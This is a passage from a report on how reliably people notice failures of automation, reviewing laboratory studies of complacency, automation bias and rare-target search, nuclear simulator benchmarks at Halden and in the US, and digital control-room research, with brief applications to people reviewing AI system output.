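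The missed callouts were lapses in a routine duty while the aircraft was working properly. A pilot who forgot to call out an altitude might still have noticed the aircraft flying straight through it, so the 25% figure is not an estimate of how often pilots miss an autopilot failure. But it is more than eighty times the handbook's rate for misreading a meter, which makes it hard to assume that long experience reduces monitoring errors to the level of reading errors.

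### Automation that nearly always works

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people caught actual failures of automation. In two experiments, 40 participants used a laboratory flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. In the main version, they steered and managed the fuel by hand while a computer monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The computer's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied over time for others.

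After about 20 minutes, participants whose computer had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose computer's reliability varied. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people with other work to do apparently stopped looking for them, and stopped sooner when the reliability was constant. An assessor who tested operators on monitoring alone would greatly underestimate how often they miss failures when they have other work.

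Several failures in a session is still a lot by a plant's standards. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) used only one, and fewer people noticed it when it came late in the session than early. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) included only one automation failure in three sessions, in which participants flew by hand and watched several aircraft displays, to study how the system's reliability, the complexity of the displays, and the participants' trust and experience affected monitoring. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, had already concluded that when a system is highly reliable, a more complex task and extensive experience may severely impair people's ability to notice unexpected states. If that is right, the long-serving operators a plant trusts most could be among the more likely to miss a failure in a system that has always worked.

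A single-failure experiment comes closest to the supervisor's situation, but it needs many participants because each one supplies only one demand. If 20 out of 40 people miss the failure, the true miss rate could be anything from about 35% to 65%. The experimenter cannot run the same 40 people again, because someone who has just experienced a failure will probably watch the automation more closely. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% takes about 300 demands, and would therefore take about 300 new participants.

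### The same events with and without an aid

People who miss a failure of automation might have missed the same event without automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?*. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half with a computerised aid and half with only the flight instruments. The aid monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. It was very reliable but not perfect.

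Students with an automated aid could make errors of omission, by missing an event that the aid had missed, and errors of commission, by following a recommendation that the instruments contradicted. Students who relied on the instruments without the aid did better, and Aviation Today describes the aided students' response rates as nowhere near theirs.

Both groups faced the same events, so general inattention can hardly explain the difference. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report on the experiment, attributes at least the omissions to the presence of the aid. It also records that the aid modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly.

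The value of such an aid therefore depends on how often it fails. In a hypothetical example, people without an aid respond correctly to 90% of events. With the aid, they respond correctly to 95% of the events it reports and 60% of those it misses. The aid adds five percentage points for reported events and subtracts thirty for missed ones, so it helps overall if it misses fewer than one event in seven. An aid that missed one event in a hundred would be well worth having by that measure, although its users would overlook four times as many of the unreported events as people without it. The calculation changes if the events that the aid misses are the dangerous ones.

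Not every experiment has found this effect. A simulated air traffic control experiment from the 1980s did not support the experimenters' prediction that people with a computer aid would be worse than people without one at noticing conflicts the aid overlooked. The size of the effect probably depends a good deal on the task and on what else people have to do while the aid is running.

### Rare targets in visual search

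In visual search experiments, people look through pictures for a target and say whether it is there. Nothing is automated, but targets can be much rarer than failures in a flight simulation because a person can view a thousand pictures in about an hour. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) used pictures somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

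Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people who missed rare targets had often seen them but pressed the wrong key out of habit. They had 20 young adults look for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Each person searched 200 pictures in which 50% contained a tool, 200 in which 10% did, and 1,000 in which 2% did. Ten of them could reverse their last answer by pressing another key during the next picture.

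The ten participants who could not change their answers missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools as tools became rarer. The ten who could change them missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Before corrections, this second group had missed 8%, 19% and 27%, about the same as the first. So when tools were rarest, more than half of the misses were slips that people could correct a moment later. Almost all the corrections were of misses, even though nobody told the participants whether their answers were right.

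The usual explanation is that people raise their criterion when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a consistent finding in earlier research. Fleck and Mitroff's figures fit it well. In the group without corrections, false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.22% and then 0.06% as tools became rarer, while calculated sensitivity (d′) was about 3.7 in all three conditions. People could still tell pictures with a tool from those without one equally well, at least on average, but they said "tool" less readily. The figures are also consistent with slips, since a habit of pressing the "no tool" key would reduce both hits and false alarms.

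The objection helps a supervisor more when the work is fast. Fleck and Mitroff's participants answered in under three seconds on average. They note that airport screeners take three to five seconds over a bag, while radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and so are less prone to slips of the finger. A reviewer who clicks "approve" on an AI system's output every few seconds resembles the screener and might correct many misses with an undo button, but the button would not help the tank's operator, who has not looked at the gauge.

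One kind of target can also be rare even when targets in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports results from a mobile-phone baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, which could explain some of the gap. Still, the result suggests that dealing with frequent minor faults, such as a valve that jams every week, may not make a plant's operators any more likely to notice an unusual one, such as a stuck sensor.

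Feedback seems to matter nearly as much as rarity. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Song and Wolfe in which people watched for road hazards. Rare hazards produced the usual rise in misses only if participants learned after each trial whether they had been right. Lyu and colleagues found something similar when novices and experts searched for abnormal blood cells. Repeated confirmation that there was no target seems to make people reluctant to report one. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead widen a category to include milder cases as it becomes rare.

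The tank's operator gets a kind of feedback all day, because the tank doesn't overflow. Someone who reviews an AI system's rejections of job applicants seldom finds out what the rejected applicants were like, and could drift in either direction. The effect of rarity on real supervisors may therefore differ in direction as well as size.

The table puts the measured rates side by side.

| Experiment | What people had to notice | How often it occurred | Missed |
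|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | Target in a picture | 50% of pictures | 7% |
| Wolfe and colleagues | The same | 1% of pictures | 30% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | Tool in a picture | 50% of pictures | 10% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | The same | 10% of pictures | 19% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | The same | 2% of pictures | 31% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, with corrections | The same | 50% of pictures | 4% |
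| Fleck and Mitroff, with corrections | The same | 10% of pictures | 10% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, with corrections | The same | 2% of pictures | 10% |
| Baggage-screening game | Illegal item in a bag | More than 1% of the time | 8% |
| Baggage-screening game | The same | Less than 0.15% of the time | 73% |
| Casner and Schooler | Altitude at which a callout is due | About every 5.5 minutes | 25% |

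Within each search experiment, participants generally missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. Across experiments, however, target frequency predicts the miss rate poorly. Wolfe's participants missed 30% of targets that appeared 1% of the time, while players of the phone game missed only 8% of targets that appeared slightly more often. An analyst therefore can't fit one curve to these results and use it to estimate how often operators in a plant would miss a failure.

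### How much of the task to automate

Designers can also decide how much of a task to automate. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if it reached a later stage of the task or did more of the work within a stage. In a hospital, for instance, the stages might be drawing attention to an abnormal symptom, combining several symptoms into a diagnosis, recommending a treatment, and delivering the drug through a pump.

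The experiments measured such different things that Onnasch and colleagues compared rankings instead of scores. Their statistic, Kendall's tau, is +1 if performance improves with every increase in automation, −1 if it gets worse every time, and around 0 if there is no consistent direction. Taking one tau from each experiment, they found an average of +0.51 for routine work with the automation running properly (16 experiments) and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down (nine experiments). They call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees have farther to fall.

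"Performance after a breakdown" here means how well people did the task by hand once they had to take it back, not whether they noticed that the automation had failed. The meta-analysis counts missed failures and wrongly followed advice, along with questionnaire results, under situation awareness, meaning people's grasp of what is going on. On average, situation awareness got worse with more automation (tau = −0.29 over 11 experiments), but four experiments showed no effect and two showed an improvement. So the evidence that heavier automation leaves people worse at taking over is somewhat firmer than the evidence that it makes them miss more failures.

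The pattern looked sharpest where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this change, the average tau was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Judging by the results listed for each experiment, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. Tau also measures how consistent the direction of a change is, not its size, so −0.90 could reflect a small but consistent loss.

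Onnasch and colleagues advise designers who worry about breakdowns to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. On the tank, the computer might work out that the sensor has probably stuck and leave the operator to decide whether to close the inlet. The advice is sensible even if the −0.90 turns out to be too high, because waiting for a person does little harm on a process as slow as a filling tank. The delay would be a serious drawback in a system that has to act within a second. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results of this kind predict performance in settings as complex as a control room.

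### What makes people check more

Warning people is the easiest remedy, but it seems to be one of the weakest. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, and simple practice does not overcome complacency. Experts are affected as well as novices, and in one study by Mosier and colleagues, more experienced pilots were more prone to omissions. This is discouraging because the AI Act relies partly on overseers remaining aware of their own automation bias.

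Even experienced radiologists can be misled by medical AI. When Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists wrong recommendations about mammograms, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience, though the less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the system. A hospital may catch more of the system's errors by relying on a senior radiologist rather than a junior one, but it cannot assume that the senior radiologist's judgment is independent of the system's recommendations.

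The evidence on accountability is more mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) tested airline pilots on flights where they could make errors of omission and commission, and made some of them accountable for their performance. This made no significant difference. But pilots in either group who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The experimenters found this only when they looked back through the data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. An employer who adds a signature box to a form is also imposing accountability from outside, and has little reason to expect fewer misses from it.

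Pilots in the same experiment also tended to "remember" seeing cues that were absent but would normally have accompanied the event. Supervisors who are asked afterwards what they checked may therefore give an honest but wrong answer.

Remedies that change the task have done better, although not reliably. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, such as having two people search together or making searchers slow down. The one method that worked was inserting short bursts of pictures in which targets were common, with feedback only during the bursts. People found more of the rare targets afterwards, but they also raised more false alarms, as one would expect if the bursts had lowered their criterion.

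*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tests a gentler version of the same idea. The experimenters scattered probes, which were pictures with known targets, among the ordinary pictures and told people after each probe whether they had been right. When people searched for a T among Ls, this reduced misses. But in a second experiment with two rare letters, T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the probes.

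An employer could do this with AI output by planting known errors among real cases and telling reviewers which ones they missed. If the result with letters carries over, the planted errors would need to cover the kinds of mistake the AI system makes. Reviewers who had practised on wrong totals might be no better at spotting an invented quotation. Feedback can also overcorrect. In a mammography task that Caruso and colleagues describe, feedback that exaggerated people's misses turned the usual bias against reporting cancer into a bias towards reporting it.

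Bainbridge's proposal of short spells of hands-on control has some experimental support too. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), the division of work between person and computer changed during the session, either according to a model or in response to the person's performance. Both versions improved people's monitoring of the automation. Unlike a warning, a spell of manual control makes the operator look at the gauges, and it gives the assessor some actions to count.

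### Whether a miss shows complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh called their result complacency, meaning that people checked automation less often than its reliability warranted. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a miss alone does not show complacency. Someone with several things to watch has to look away from each some of the time, and will miss whatever happens there meanwhile. Judging whether that person was complacent requires knowing how often a good supervisor would have looked.

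Suppose the best plan for a busy operator is to check a certain gauge every ten minutes. A fault appears on it at a random moment, stays visible for four minutes and then clears. An operator who follows the plan perfectly will miss six in ten of these faults. An operator who checks every five minutes and neglects the rest of the plant will miss only two in ten, and so will seem more conscientious if judged by misses on this gauge, despite being the worse operator.

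The right amount of checking also depends on how long a check takes and how much work it could save. If walking out to the tank to confirm its level takes five minutes, and the sensor has a one in a thousand chance of being stuck on any given shift, one walk per shift is worthwhile only if it saves more than 5,000 minutes of work, or about 83 hours, when the sensor is stuck. Preventing a petrol overflow would easily save that much, but preventing a spill of a few litres of water would not, so an operator who skips the walk when only a little water could spill is being reasonable.

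*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides a standard for judging monitoring. It calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and assigns a penalty to departures from it. The best pattern of looking is the same however reliable the automation is. Applied to earlier data, the model shows that people with constant, highly reliable automation incurred larger penalties than they would have with the best pattern. This supports the claim that they were complacent, though the conclusion depends on the penalties in the model. It seems odd that more reliable automation should never warrant fewer glances, and different assumptions could well give a different best pattern.

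Researchers can also record operators' checking directly, for example with an eye tracker or a log of the pages they open. These records show whether an operator looked, which a missed failure does not, even when the automation is working correctly. Researchers still need a standard for how often an operator should look before they can say that someone looked too seldom.

Moray and Inagaki seem to be right that a miss, or even a high miss rate, does not show that the operator was careless. But their objection does not change the risk calculation. Petrol spills whether the operator was complacent or was sensibly attending to another tank, and the analyst needs to know how often it spills in either case. The remedy does depend on the cause, because better monitoring habits can't help an operator who already divides attention as well as possible. In that case, the plant needs an alarm or another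 operator.

### From the experiment to the plant

The main strength of these experiments is that researchers can randomly assign people to different kinds of automation. When the groups are otherwise alike and face the same events, a difference in misses must come from the automation or from chance, and a large enough sample makes chance an unlikely explanation. Years of records from two plants could not isolate the effect of automation as well, because the plants would also differ in staff, equipment and much else. Experiments can also show roughly how large the difference is under their own conditions. Fleck and Mitroff, for example, found that misses rose threefold when tools became 25 times rarer.

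These results are hard to convert into a miss rate for the tank. In the experiment without corrections, each fivefold drop in frequency added about ten percentage points to the miss rate. If this continued, people would miss about 65% of targets that appeared once in 10,000 pictures. With corrections, the miss rate was 10% in both of the last two conditions, and if it stayed flat it would still be 10% at that frequency. Each extrapolation starts from one experiment with the same pictures, yet they differ by a factor of more than six. Neither applies to a failure that comes once in several years, which has no obvious equivalent of "one picture".

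It is unclear whether laboratory rates are too high or too low. Participants know they are in an experiment and probably expect something to happen, which should make them more watchful than an operator on an ordinary night shift. They also have little practice and nothing to lose, and they usually lack the colleagues and independent alarms that a plant provides. These differences have opposite effects, and nobody can determine the net effect without measuring trained staff at work or in a realistic simulator. Casner and Schooler partly addressed this by testing airline pilots, but the callouts came every few minutes, and the pilots knew in advance that they would have to make them.

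## Simulator studies with trained crews

A full-scope simulator reproduces a plant's entire control room and connects it to a computer model of the plant. Crews of licensed operators use real emergency procedures there, and an instructor can stop a pump or freeze a gauge at a chosen moment. Each staged failure requires a response from the crew, so researchers can observe in a few weeks as many cases as a plant would produce in decades. A crew has to notice the trouble, agree on what it is, find the right procedure and finish the work in time. The simulator's log and the video recordings show which step delayed or stopped the crew.

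### Fourteen crews at Halden

NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, published in 2014, was the first major comparison between analysts' predictions and what real crews did in a full-scope simulator. Fourteen licensed crews from one plant came to the Halden laboratory in Norway and handled two kinds of accident, each in a basic and a complicated version.

Both accidents involve the steam generators, where hot water from the reactor runs through thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water around them. In the first, a tube breaks and radioactive water leaks into the surrounding water. The crew has to find the leaking generator, isolate it, cool the reactor and lower its pressure. In the second, the steam generators lose their water supply. Before they boil dry, the crew should start bleed and feed, an emergency form of cooling that lets hot water out of the reactor through relief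 valves while pumps force cold water in.

The researchers set a criterion for failing each task, usually a time limit. A simulator problem left only ten crews to analyse for the second accident.

| Task | Complication | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Find and isolate the leaking generator | None | 1 of 14 |
| The same | Broken steam line, no radiation readings | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor | None | 1 of 14 |
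| The same | Steam lines already isolated | 0 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure | None | 1 of 14 |
| The same | Fault in a coolant pump | 2 of 14 |
| A later, well-practised step | None | 0 of 14 |
| Deal with a relief valve that has not shut | Trouble easy to see | 0 of 7 |
| The same | Leak hard to see | 7 of 7 |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators are dry | None | 0 of 10 |
| The same | Two of three level gauges wrong | 7 of 10 |
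| Start it later, before the core is damaged | Two of three level gauges wrong | 0 of 7 |

Three of these tasks depended on recognising a condition, and each came in an easy form with good indications and a hard form with missing or misleading ones. Crews failed the easy forms 1 time in 31 and the hard forms 21 times in 31. They failed 4 times in 70 in the five tasks that consisted mostly of practised steps, such as cooling the reactor. The researchers designed the hard forms to produce failures, so 21 in 31 does not estimate the failure rate in a real plant. Some of the hard forms also gave the crews more work, but the crews and most of the required actions were the same in both forms, so poor indications probably account for much of the difference.

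The incorrect level gauges gave the crews a problem similar to the tank operator's. Their procedure told them to start bleed and feed once the level in two generators fell below 12%. Two of the three gauges had stopped at readings above 12%, so a crew that waited for the gauges to meet this criterion would never have started.

Three crews started in time, but two of them did so because their earlier actions had raised the reactor's pressure, which triggered a different rule for starting. Only the third started because it had worked out that the gauges were wrong, and the expert who rated it gave it a low score for then waiting too long. Two more crews suspected the gauges but kept trying to restore the normal water supply, and were four and seven minutes late. In one of these crews, the supervisor disagreed with the operators' suspicions. The remaining five crews did not notice, although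 two had the trend curves on display.

An assessor could therefore report a failure rate of 70%, or 90% if lucky successes do not count. Excluding the two crews that succeeded by luck, five of the remaining eight never noticed the faulty gauges. THERP's draft gives a 0.1 probability of failing to recognise a jammed instrument, and IDHEAS-ECA gives 0.3 for misleading key information. Five failures in eight could fairly easily occur by chance if the true probability were 0.3, but would be very unlikely if it were 0.1. The comparison is not entirely fair to THERP, because these crews were one operator short and the person who normally watched the levels had taken on the missing operator's work.

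The result for the relief valve that leaked after the crew had closed it is harder to interpret. All seven crews failed to detect the leak within the five minutes allowed, but they were following their procedure on to other steps, and clearer signs appeared only after the time was up. As with the flat line at Buncefield, it is debatable whether it was fair to expect them to notice.

### The smallest rate that 14 crews can show

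With 14 crews, the smallest observable failure rate above zero is 1 in 14, or about 7%. If the true failure rate for a task is 1 in 14, there is about a 35% chance that none of the crews will fail. If the true rate is 0.3%, the handbook's rate for misreading a meter, that chance is 96%.

Bye, who helped run the study, writes that 14 successes in 14 attempts could mean a failure rate of one in 100 or one in 100,000. The NRC puts the plausible range for the failure rate after such a result at 0.0001 to 0.13, and concludes that the data provide little information about error probabilities much below 0.05.

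High failure rates are easier to estimate. After 7 failures in 14 attempts, the true rate probably lies between 23% and 77%, a wide range but enough to reject a prediction of 1%. A simulator study of this size can therefore show that an estimate for a hard task is too optimistic, but it cannot confirm that crews are highly reliable at an easy one.

The researchers learned more from the runs by looking at how close each crew came to failing. In the basic tube rupture, one crew exceeded the time limit for isolating the generator, and four others had less than two minutes left. A count of failures would not distinguish those four from a crew with ten minutes left. The researchers used such near misses, along with the difficulties they saw on video, to rank the tasks from hardest to easiest. The ranking involves judgment, but it shows differences in difficulty that failure counts miss.

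### How well the analysts predicted the crews

While the crews worked through the accidents, 13 teams of analysts predicted the results, using most of the well-known methods. They had detailed descriptions of the scenarios but no results. The assessors summarised the predictions before they saw how the crews had done, and the Halden staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions.

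The teams' estimates for the same task typically differed by a factor of about ten for the loss of water supply and up to a hundred for the broken tube, even after the assessors set aside the highest and lowest. Many analysts were too optimistic about the hardest tasks, which were finding the leaking generator without radiation readings, detecting the leaking valve and recognising the need for bleed and feed despite wrong gauge readings. For easy tasks, the plausible range was so wide that almost any estimate fell inside it.

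No method gave consistently high or low figures. Regulators often let companies use a simple method for a first pass because they assume its figures err on the safe side. The NRC found no support for that assumption in any of the methods tested.

Some teams misjudged the crews because they considered only the first diagnosis and assumed that following the procedures would be enough after that. In the complicated scenarios, the procedures did not fit the situation exactly, so crews had to keep interpreting what they saw. Other teams correctly identified what would trouble the crews but barely raised their error probabilities to account for it. In methods such as ATHEANA, analysts describe how a crew might fail. Their narratives often resembled what the crews did, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate.

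The assessors also found a problem with how most teams had treated dependence, the effect of one failure on the chance of another. Those teams had assumed that a crew that failed to start bleed and feed before the generators were dry would be likely to fail again. Seven crews did fail at that point, but all seven started it before the core was damaged. They had about 25 more minutes, and the trend curves had become flat lines at different levels, which made the faulty gauges easier to spot. Under THERP's high dependence, each crew would have had at least an even chance of failing again, so the probability of all seven succeeding would be less than one in a hundred. Under moderate dependence, it would be about one in three. The result therefore counts against the strongest assumptions, and it suggests that analysts should ask what new information will reach a crew after its first mistake.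 THERP's usual questions, such as whether the same people are involved, do not cover that.

The crews varied more than most methods allow for. They took different routes through the procedures, which changed the state of the plant they faced later. Bye describes a related Halden experiment in which crews that thought well together were faster at diagnosing complicated accidents, but not standard ones. If this holds generally, a plant that tests its crews only on standard accidents won't find out which crews would struggle with complicated ones.

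Another set of Halden experiments, with American operators, raises doubts about the shift technical advisor, a safeguard that many plants rely on. The advisor is supposed to stand back from the procedures and check the crew's overall understanding, but in practice advisors tended to follow the procedure with the crew and double-check the steps. An analyst who treated the advisor as an independent check would probably overrate the crew.

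### The American follow-up

Almost every method at Halden had only one team using it, so nobody could tell whether a bad prediction came from the method or from the people applying it. To separate the two, *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) assigned each of four methods to two or three teams, with nine teams in all. Unlike the Halden teams, these teams could visit the plant and interview its trainers. Four American crews then worked through three scenarios on their own plant's simulator.

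With four crews, the smallest observable rate above zero is 25%, so the counts alone are of limited use. How the crews succeeded or failed is more informative.

In one scenario, as at Halden, the steam generators lost their water supply and an indication was false. A pump appeared to be delivering full flow, but an open valve diverted the water before it reached the generator. All four crews noticed that the level kept falling, and they started bleed and feed within 10 to 17 minutes of shutting down the reactor, when they had 45 minutes to do so. These crews practised a loss of water supply at least every two years, compared with every six at the Halden crews' plant, and they had trained on this valve fault. Their level gauges were also working, so they could compare the supposed flow with a true level, whereas at Halden the level readings were wrong. A supervisor's chance of catching a false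 reading seems to depend a good deal on whether another reading conflicts with it.

Later in the same scenario, a tube broke. Three of the four crews failed to isolate the generator and control the pressure within 40 minutes, but two of those three still prevented a steam release through the relief valve. The failure rate is therefore 75% if failure means missing the time limit and 25% if it means releasing steam.

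All four crews failed a task in the second scenario. An electrical fault set off many alarms, and amid them the large pumps that circulate the reactor's water lost the cooling for their seals. The crews had seven to nine minutes to start a small backup pump before the seals became too hot. They noticed the loss of cooling after four to six minutes. No crew started the pump in time, because they had only one to four minutes left and the instruction to start it was further on in the procedures. An analyst could therefore correctly credit the crews with noticing the loss and still get the outcome wrong.

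The third scenario was an ordinary broken tube with no complications, and all three crews that attempted it succeeded.

The analysts' error probabilities differed less than in the Halden study. The plant visits may have helped, but some of the analysts had also taken part in that study and most knew its results. Teams using the same method still disagreed. They understood the trainers' interview answers differently, estimated different times for the same actions, and made different allowances for a crew's chance to correct its mistakes.

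Even similar probabilities could be misleading, because teams sometimes reached them for different reasons. Forester and colleagues found cases where one team expected trouble in the diagnosis and the other in carrying out the steps. A plant manager who wanted to reduce the risk would get different advice from each team about what to fix.

### Pooling training sessions

Nuclear operators train on simulators regularly, so researchers can add to their small samples by recording ordinary training. In the United States, the Scenario Authoring, Characterization and Debriefing Application (SACADA) divides training scenarios into small objectives and records the conditions in which crews met or missed them. The Human Reliability data Extraction framework (HuREX) collects data from simulators of digital control rooms in South Korea. A newer Korean method, EMBRACE, calculates human error probabilities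 from the HuREX data (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2024, *Human errors and influencing factors in digital control rooms*). Idaho National Laboratory's SHEEP programme uses a simplified simulator. A simpler plant should take less time to learn and run, so researchers can collect more trials, but the work is less realistic.

Pooling results can greatly improve the resolution. If 50 crews each respond to a certain alarm 20 times a year in training, there are 1,000 demands a year, and if no crew misses one, the miss rate is probably below 0.3%. With only fourteen crews and one attempt each, a record of no misses would not be enough to show that the rate was below 19%.

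Training consists mostly of situations that crews are expected to handle. Bye argues that the rare, confusing cases, where Halden's crews failed most, will seldom turn up in normal sessions, so researchers will still have to stage them separately. He also asks how an analyst would know that two situations are similar enough to use the same number for both. Crews might respond to the same high-level alarm during a practised drill and during an electrical fault, but a figure that combines the two may not describe either situation accurately. Bye concludes that even with a large database, analysts need an HRA method to apply its figures to the accident in question, which again requires their judgment.

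In the tank example, pooled simulator records could give a sound estimate of how often crews respond to the high-level alarm. They would be much less useful for estimating how often crews notice the stuck gauge, unless trainers regularly froze gauges without warning.

### What screens change

Researchers have compiled long lists of new errors operators can make in digital control rooms. Cheng and colleagues list eight for on-screen controls alone but give no rates for them. These errors include operating the wrong item on the right screen, choosing "auto" instead of "manual", and forgetting to press the button that confirms a command.

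There is better evidence on how long operators take. Ulrich and Boring timed each step in starting a turbine, using 253 observations from a simulator with conventional controls and 179 from one with a digital interface. Operators took longer to find information, read it and act on it with the digital interface, but they took about as long to make decisions with either. Steps that only involved finding the right page took 30 seconds on average. The operators had years of practice with conventional controls and only a short introduction to the digital ones, so some of the difference would probably disappear with experience. Still, a crew with one to four minutes to save its pump seals could lose much of that time to a few 30-second searches.

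Porthin, Liinasuo and Kling, in *HRA of digital control rooms*, describe a Brookhaven National Laboratory study in which operators under high workload spent less effort managing the interface and so failed to retrieve information they might have needed. On a wall of gauges, an operator can notice an odd reading while looking for something else.

The newest measurements concern large overview screens, which are meant to restore some of that shared view. Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald (2024), in *Measuring Nuclear Control Room Operators' Performance in the Context of Overview Displays*, asked 25 licensed operators short questions about the state of a simulated plant. The first 12 used an overview screen that matched the workstations and answered 90% of the questions correctly. The other 13 used one with a different design and colour code and answered 86% correctly.

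Fernandes and colleagues recommend consistent designs and suggest that mismatched screens may take more mental effort to use. Their data give little support for this, though it is plausible. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, and so could the differences between using the overview, the workstation or both. The second group was slower, but it included operators from another type of reactor, who took about twice as long as the rest.

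The overall accuracy is more interesting for a reliability analyst. THERP's draft gives an error rate of 0.001 for a digital readout, while these operators failed to answer 10% to 14% of questions correctly. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the operators were under time pressure and did not know the displays. They could also press "don't know", and the published averages do not separate those answers from wrong ones. Still, "don't know" answers would have to make up nearly all of the shortfall to explain the roughly hundredfold gap on their own.

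In a review for the British nuclear regulator, ONR, Frazer Nash sorted published error data into seven groups: complexity, available time, teamwork, procedures, navigation, reading data and operating controls. It also compared tasks that depend mainly on a team's thinking with those that consist mainly of one person's actions. It concluded that methods for predicting errors of thinking with digital interfaces are not yet fully developed. Until they are, the regulator still has to decide what to accept from companies. During that time, a company should rely less on a calculated probability and do more to show that its designers looked for likely errors and reduced them.

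For the tank, the company would have to explain how a stuck sensor could mislead an operator and what the designers did about it, such as adding a second sensor and an alarm for when the two disagree. An inspector can check that explanation. The advice is sensible, but it does not supply the error probability that the risk calculation needs, and an inspector still cannot tell whether the improved design is good enough or only better than the old one. The reviewers also found no detectable overlap between the large literature on interface design and work on error probabilities, so a company can expect little help in translating design improvements into probabilities.

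### Whether trained crews show the laboratory effect

The lumberjack effect, in which more automation helps while it works and hurts when it fails, may not apply to trained crews. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested licensed operators with different degrees of automation in a full-scope nuclear simulator and did not find this trade-off.

Christopher Wickens, Linda Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, who had worked on the meta-analysis, replied with Angelia Sebok that this was not a proper test. They objected to the kind of automation used and to the way Jamieson and Skraaning had measured how well the operators understood the situation. The experiment also had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show whether operators had gained anything from automation that they might then lose. They added that the operators' own ratings did fit the expected pattern, and that the sample may have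 been too small to detect it in the other measures.

Sample size is a serious concern for any experiment with professional crews. Suppose heavier automation doubles the miss rate from 20% to 40%. An experiment that counted misses, with 14 crews in each condition, would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five, so failing to find one would be weak evidence that heavier automation has no effect on misses.

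But the reply does not make the laboratory results more representative. Crews have colleagues who may notice what one person overlooks, and procedures that have them recheck the gauges, so automation could well affect them less than it affects a student working alone. Cheng and colleagues report that in studies of automated cars and ships, people who supervised more capable automation failed more often to take over. The pattern therefore extends beyond the student laboratory, though a driver has seconds to react and usually no crew. The Halden and American benchmarks cannot show how much automation affects crews, because they varied the difficulty of the accident and not the amount of automation. Designers have reason to worry about the effect in a control room but no good estimate of its size.

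### What a staged failure leaves out

Crews enter a simulator expecting trouble. In the American study, the water supply failed two minutes into the first scenario, and the tube broke about one minute into the third. The crews did not have to stay alert through hours of uneventful operation first. As in the laboratory, their miss rate is therefore probably lower than it would be for the same fault on a quiet night.

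Cheng and colleagues distinguish passive takeovers, in which the automation signals that it cannot handle the situation, from proactive ones, in which the automation fails without detecting it and the person has to discover the failure. Most of what the benchmark crews did came after something had alerted them, so it was closer to a passive takeover. The misleading gauges and the leaking valve did test whether crews would discover a hidden fault, but only during an emergency, when they were wide awake and very busy. A supervisor usually has to discover a fault during a quiet period, when they are less alert and have little to do.

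Sessions are also short compared with real accidents. The longest American scenario lasted about two hours, and some crew members already complained of fatigue. Bye reports that after the first hour of an emergency, procedures tend to fit the situation less well and people get tired, so crews may make more of their own decisions and more mistakes in the later hours.

Finally, instructors can stage only failures that somebody has thought of. The American crews recognised that the flow reading was false partly because they had practised this failure, and they had practised it because valves of that kind had already been left open at their plant.

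## Observing supervisors at work

Field researchers can watch supervisors on ordinary days, when few of them expect anything to go wrong. But the researchers seldom know when the automation has failed, whereas a simulator instructor always does. Most field studies therefore measure something easier to see than a missed failure. Some record behaviour expected of good supervisors, such as looking at the road or rejecting a bad command. Others test whether people can still do the job without the automation. Only a few count missed failures, usually because someone planted them.

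### An observer in the cockpit

In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), a trained observer, usually a pilot at the same airline, rides in the cockpit's spare seat on scheduled flights. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) advises airlines to observe at least 50 flights in each fleet. After each flight the observer writes an account of what went wrong, who noticed, what the crew did about it and how it ended. A small group of airline and pilots' representatives then checks the records against the manuals and deletes any mistaken errors, such as the omission of a callout that the airline never required.

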